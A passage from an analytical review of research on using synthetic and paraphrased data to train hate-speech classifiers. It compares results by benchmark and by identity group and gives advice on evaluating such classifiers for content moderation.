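| LLaMA, slot filling | 46.51 | 49.03 | 47.97 | 47.23 |
| LLaMA, whole post | 46.84 | 49.53 | 47.14 | 43.03 |

Every model did better on TARGET when synthetic posts made up 75% of its training data than when it trained on real posts alone. The whole-post classifiers gained about 3 points on TARGET but lost 12 on PLEAD, so replacement is a bad choice for them unless the platform's posts look much more like TARGET than PLEAD. The slot-filling models gained about as much on TARGET and lost almost nothing on PLEAD.

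The explanations improved much more. Production F1 rose from 22.95 to 44.98 for Gemma at a 75% share, and the proportion of trees that exactly matched the reference rose from 0.50% to 5.91%.

The gains in intent are uneven, as the scores for the slot-filling models show:

| What is new in the test | Gemma, 0% → 75% | LLaMA, 0% → 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 56.3 → 60.1 | 53.8 → 56.0 |
| Insults and threats | 60.4 → 59.7 | 59.3 → 58.4 |
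| Targets, and insults or threats | 55.4 → 57.4 | 51.8 → 54.2 |
| Rejections of an insult or threat | 75.8 → 63.2 | 68.9 → 63.5 |
| Hate entities | 20.9 → 30.9 | 23.7 → 30.8 |
| Expressions of support | 55.7 → 59.2 | 55.9 → 61.9 |
| Hate entities and expressions of support | 21.3 → 26.9 | 22.4 → 29.0 |
| Rejections of support for a hate entity | 66.8 → 64.4 | 64.8 → 53.7 |

A geometric mean responds to relative changes, so the large relative gains on the two hardest tests, which concern unfamiliar hate entities, affect it strongly. With an ordinary average, the gain for slot filling shrinks from 3.4 to 1.2 points for Gemma and from 2.5 to 0.9 for LLaMA. PLEAD has few posts that support hate crimes, which probably explains why models trained on it alone did badly on those two tests.

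The losses matter more for moderation, because a platform using a model trained mostly on synthetic data would remove more posts by people who object to hate speech. Every post in the two rejection tests is harmless and quotes a hateful opinion to oppose it. Gemma trained on real data wrongly flagged about 24% of the posts that reject an insult or threat, compared with 37% when three quarters of the data were synthetic. Calabrese and colleagues attribute this to the models marking more phrases overall, which makes the rule more likely to be triggered.

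TARGET also has weaknesses as a test of generalisation. All its posts are synthetic, and only about 76% of the sampled intent labels were correct. The best score, 51.53, is far below that, so mislabelling does not account for most of the errors, but it could hide differences of 1 to 3 points. The same language models wrote both TARGET and U-PLEAD, so models trained on U-PLEAD had already been trained on posts in the style of the test posts. That may explain part of the rise in production F1, which was about as high when training included no real posts (44.72 for Gemma).

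The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Some of TARGET's "new" insults come from groups of PLEAD phrases that U-PLEAD did not use, so the models trained entirely on PLEAD may have seen them. This could explain why replacement gave no gain on new insults and threats. A test on human-written posts from another source would avoid both problems, but the paper does not include one.

### PersonaHate against classifiers trained on human-written posts

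Zhang and colleagues built PersonaHate using personas, eight generators and six model judges, and tested it entirely on outside data. They trained several classifiers on its 67,452 balanced texts about 34 identity groups and ran them on four benchmarks. HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech contain posts written by people, while HateBenchSet contains posts written by language models and uses the same 34 groups.

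The table gives F1 on the hateful class. The column of averages for the three human-written sets is calculated from the paper's scores:

| Classifier | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average of these three | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on PersonaHate | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on PersonaHate | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 87.1 |
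| LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on Dynamic | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate-speech datasets | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 70.6 | 85.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 76.8 | 57.8 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 89.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, prompted | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 78.4 | 89.1 |

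(The PersonaHate rows are averages over five training runs. Elsewhere the paper gives DeBERTa-v3 scores of 70.9 on HateXplain and 89.8 on HateBenchSet.)

DeBERTa-v3 averaged 77.5 across all four benchmarks, higher than Llama Guard 3 (74.3), OpenAI Moderation (73.6) and LFTW-RoBERTa (75.2), but lower than Cardiff-RoBERTa (78.5), Claude Opus 4.6 (78.6), GPT-4o-mini (79.7) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama (81.1). This is a strong result for a model with 184 million parameters and no human-labelled hate speech in its training set.

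The result for synthetic training looks weaker without HateBenchSet, where it has an obvious advantage. On the three human-written sets, DeBERTa-v3 only ties with LFTW-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on human-written posts. Comparing the two versions of RoBERTa is fairer, and the one trained on PersonaHate scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained on Dynamic. This comparison is the study's closest measure of how much human-written training posts help outside their own domain, although the two training sets also differ in size, definitions and much else.

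HateXplain is also not fully independent of PersonaHate, because Zhang and colleagues used HateXplain's labels to choose how many judges had to agree. The effect is probably small, since they chose from only four thresholds. A larger problem is that they left out posts labelled "offensive" in the datasets with that class. Those posts are the hardest to tell apart from hate, and a platform cannot leave them out. If Davidson was among Cardiff-RoBERTa's 13 training datasets, that may explain the model's score of 90.8 on it.

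Zhang and colleagues also continued training existing classifiers on PersonaHate, and report significant gains for all of them. The next table separates the human-written benchmarks from the average:

| Classifier before further training | Change in F1, all four benchmarks | Change in F1, three human-written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +2.1 | 0.0 |
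| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +7.7 | +7.7 |

The two Detoxify models, which had learned from general toxic comments, improved a little on human-written posts. LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa had already learned from human-labelled hate speech, and their whole gain came from HateBenchSet. Cardiff-RoBERTa fell from 90.8 to 84.6 on Davidson. Llama had no training specific to the task and improved everywhere. On this evidence, the synthetic texts are useful when a classifier has no hate-speech training data but add little when it already has plenty.

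Synthetic posts seem more useful for new topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on six recent themes, including hate related to masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and used them to update three classifiers. On New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of those themes, LFTW-RoBERTa rose from 63.2 to 69.9, Cardiff-RoBERTa from 61.1 to 72.7 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 61.0 to 76.7. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8.

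These are large gains from very few texts, on topics for which a team would have no labelled posts yet. But the results table gives only F1 on the hateful class, which can be high even when a classifier flags too many posts. If half the posts in a test are hateful, flagging every post gives an F1 of 66.7. Since half of the 540 texts were hateful, the update may have taught the classifiers to flag more posts as well as to recognise the new themes.

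Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against treating PersonaHate as a replacement for human-written benchmarks. They write that real posts carry the norms and context of a platform, which generated text does not fully reproduce, and that good scores across datasets do not prove that synthetic data alone captures real hate speech.

### Groups that disappear in rewriting

Scores over a whole test set can also hide what happens to particular groups. Measuring Hate Speech records which of seven kinds of identity each post mentions: age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion and sexuality. Casula and colleagues had two annotators relabel 3,000 paraphrases and mark which of these kinds each one mentioned.

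More than a third of the paraphrases mentioned no identity group, although their originals had. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell more than mentions of religion and disability. Over half of the posts that had named several kinds of identity named only one or none after paraphrasing. For example, a post about Black women could become a post about women, or an insult aimed at nobody in particular.

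Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models most careful about the most common targets of hate. A simpler explanation for some of the losses is that a slur often both insults someone and identifies their group, so a model that removes the slur also removes the reference to the group. As with the hate labels, some of the apparent losses may also come from the change of annotators.

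A team that replaces its posts with such paraphrases ends up with fewer examples of the groups its dataset may have been designed to include. Nobody has measured how this affects the classifier's scores for each group. The HateCheck result is somewhat reassuring, because the test's cases name particular groups and the classifiers trained on paraphrases did much better on it overall, but the overall score could hide poor performance on a particular group.

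### Scores for each group

Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), measured scores by group. They added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones from Measuring Hate Speech, making the training set about 97% synthetic. They generated the posts with Llama 3.1, OPT and T5, including some versions trained to follow instructions. In half of the set-ups, they specified which kind of identity the posts should be about and requested equal numbers for each kind.

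As an alternative that takes little compute, they used Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a 2019 method that needs no language model. It makes new examples from existing ones by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. They also trained a classifier on the 1,000 real posts repeated to make 31,000.

An earlier version of the study, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), adds mixtures of EDA and generated posts. The table gives DeBERTa's F1 on hateful posts in the corpus's own test data, averaged over five runs:

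| Training data | Gender | Race | Origin | Sexuality | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 0.635 | 0.696 | 0.497 | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.545 |
| The same posts, repeated | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.568 | 0.787 | 0.571 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| With posts from Llama 3.1 | 0.678 | 0.767 | 0.578 | 0.801 | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.620 |
| With EDA | 0.687 | 0.771 | 0.582 | 0.806 | 0.601 | 0.799 | 0.589 |
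| With EDA and posts from T5 | 0.695 | 0.778 | 0.596 | 0.815 | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.588 |

(The Llama row shows the model's best set-up, in which it saw three example posts and was told the identity.)

The mixture of EDA and T5 raised F1 by 10 points for origin, 14 for religion and 11 for disability, compared with the 1,000 real posts alone. Casula and Tonelli describe these gains as "more than 10% F1". EDA alone beat every language model for every group except age.

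Much of the improvement comes from longer training rather than new text. In the 2024 version, the classifier trained on 1,000 posts made five passes through them, seeing 5,000 examples, while the classifiers with augmented data made three passes through 31,000, seeing 93,000. Repeating the real posts makes up for most of that difference in examples, and repetition alone added 7 points for origin and 9 for religion. Compared with repetition, the mixture added 3 points for origin, 6 for religion and 8 for disability, and the posts from Llama added between 1 and 7 points depending on the group.

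One result supports this reading. Annotators checked a sample of the posts that T5 wrote after seeing three examples and judged none of them realistic. Adding those posts still raised overall macro F1 from 0.773 to 0.798, about as much as EDA did. Such unrealistic posts are unlikely to have taught the classifier much about religion or disability.

In earlier work on outside data, repeating real posts also helped about as much as adding generated ones. Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on 500 tweets from the Multi-Domain Agreement dataset and tested them on other datasets. On Founta's tweets, F1 was 0.805 with no additions, 0.882 after repeating some of the real tweets, and 0.872 after adding 2,000 tweets from GPT-2 models trained on each class. They concluded that generated posts did not help reliably.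 Set size is not a confound in the paraphrase experiment by Casula and colleagues, because its real and unfiltered synthetic sets were almost the same size.

Models asked for posts about a neglected group do not always produce them. In the samples of usable posts that annotators checked, between 36% and 72% concerned the requested kind of identity. One model asked for a post about age wrote an insult about race. The models followed the instruction about hatefulness much better, and between 83% and 98% of the posts in those samples had the right hate label.

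The gap between groups hardly narrowed either. With 1,000 real posts, the widest gap was 27 points, with F1 highest for sexuality and lowest for religion. Repetition reduced the widest gap to 23 points, and neither EDA nor Llama's posts got it below 22.

On HateCheck, Casula and Tonelli found larger gains and larger differences. These are F1 scores on hateful cases:

| Training data | Women | Trans people | Gay people | Black people | Disabled people | Muslims | Immigrants |
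|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.252 | 0.216 | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| With posts from Llama 3.1 | 0.286 | 0.203 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.232 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| With EDA | 0.400 | 0.485 | 0.590 | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.546 | 0.420 |

On HateCheck, the classifier trained only on real posts missed nearly all the hate. Using Llama's posts improved detection for every group, but by only 10 points for trans people, compared with 27 for Muslims. Measuring Hate Speech groups trans people under gender, so asking for posts about gender may have produced mostly posts about women. EDA did far better than Llama for all seven groups, perhaps because deleting and replacing words at random stops a classifier from relying on a few slurs. The study doesn't report HateCheck scores for repetition, so some of these gains, too, may come from longer training.

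Zhang and colleagues also found that, with 10,000 texts from a single generator, spreading them over 34 groups instead of five raised average F1 on the four benchmarks from 72.4 to 74.7. They then trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on either about 2,000 texts about a single group or all 67,452 texts. For the 12 groups on which the model had started out weak, training on the full set gave an average F1 of 79.9 on HateBenchSet, compared with 55.6 for the single-group sets.

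They conclude that training on many groups helps each of them. But the full set was also more than thirty times as large, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more groups. Even with the full set, scores still differed widely between groups, with 87.9 for immigrants and 67.1 for Asian people.

### When an in-domain loss is worth accepting

The paraphrase experiment gives enough numbers for a rough calculation. Let w be the share of a platform's posts that resemble the training corpus, and suppose the rest resemble Multi-Domain Agreement. Replacing the real posts with Mistral's unfiltered paraphrases loses 3.9 points on the first kind and gains 17.7 on the second, so it breaks even when

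3.9w = 17.7(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.82

With the other two models' paraphrases, w is 0.80 and 0.76. Replacement would therefore pay off if more than about a fifth to a quarter of the posts came from elsewhere. (Macro F1 scores do not average exactly across mixed data, so these figures are only a guide.)

However, paraphrasing needs the labelled originals, so a team that paraphrases can train on both. The combined set scores 4.0 to 5.7 points higher than the paraphrases alone in-domain but 9.2 to 9.7 points lower on the tweets. By the same calculation, keeping the real posts is better if more than about 62% to 71% of the platform's posts resemble the corpus. Below that, dropping them may be worthwhile, but the evidence is limited to one outside dataset of tweets and uses a label that covers more than hate.

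A team that collected its training data through keyword searches can expect its live posts to differ from that data, because most users do not write posts that match the search terms. The in-domain loss is then a fairly poor guide to the loss in practice. It is a much better guide when a classifier is trained on a random sample of one forum's recent posts and used only on that forum, since a 5-point loss in-domain is then a loss on the kind of posts it will classify.

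Either kind of team would get its best evidence from a random sample of its own recent posts, labelled under its own policy. It should compare the classifiers on that sample at several decision thresholds, or with a threshold-free measure such as the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. If the classifier trained on real posts does equally well by that measure, moving its threshold is easier than generating data. The comparison should also include repetition and EDA, which take almost no effort and have matched or beaten language models.

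Scores for each group need much larger samples. To estimate recall for one group to within 10 points with 95% confidence, a team needs up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

hateful posts about that group, or about 670 for seven groups. If 3% of posts are hateful, a random sample would have to contain over 22,000 posts to include 670 hateful ones, and the rarer groups would still fall short of 96. Teams will usually have to search for posts about each group, which brings back the bias of keyword collection, or use constructed cases like HateCheck's, which cover groups evenly but read unlike most real posts.

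False alarms are easier to check, because harmless posts that mention a group are common. Two kinds of harmless post are worth counting separately. The first is posts that use words such as "woman" or "homosexual" neutrally, because the paraphrases had made such words typical of the hateful class. The second is posts that quote hate speech to reject it, because the slot-filling models got worse on them.
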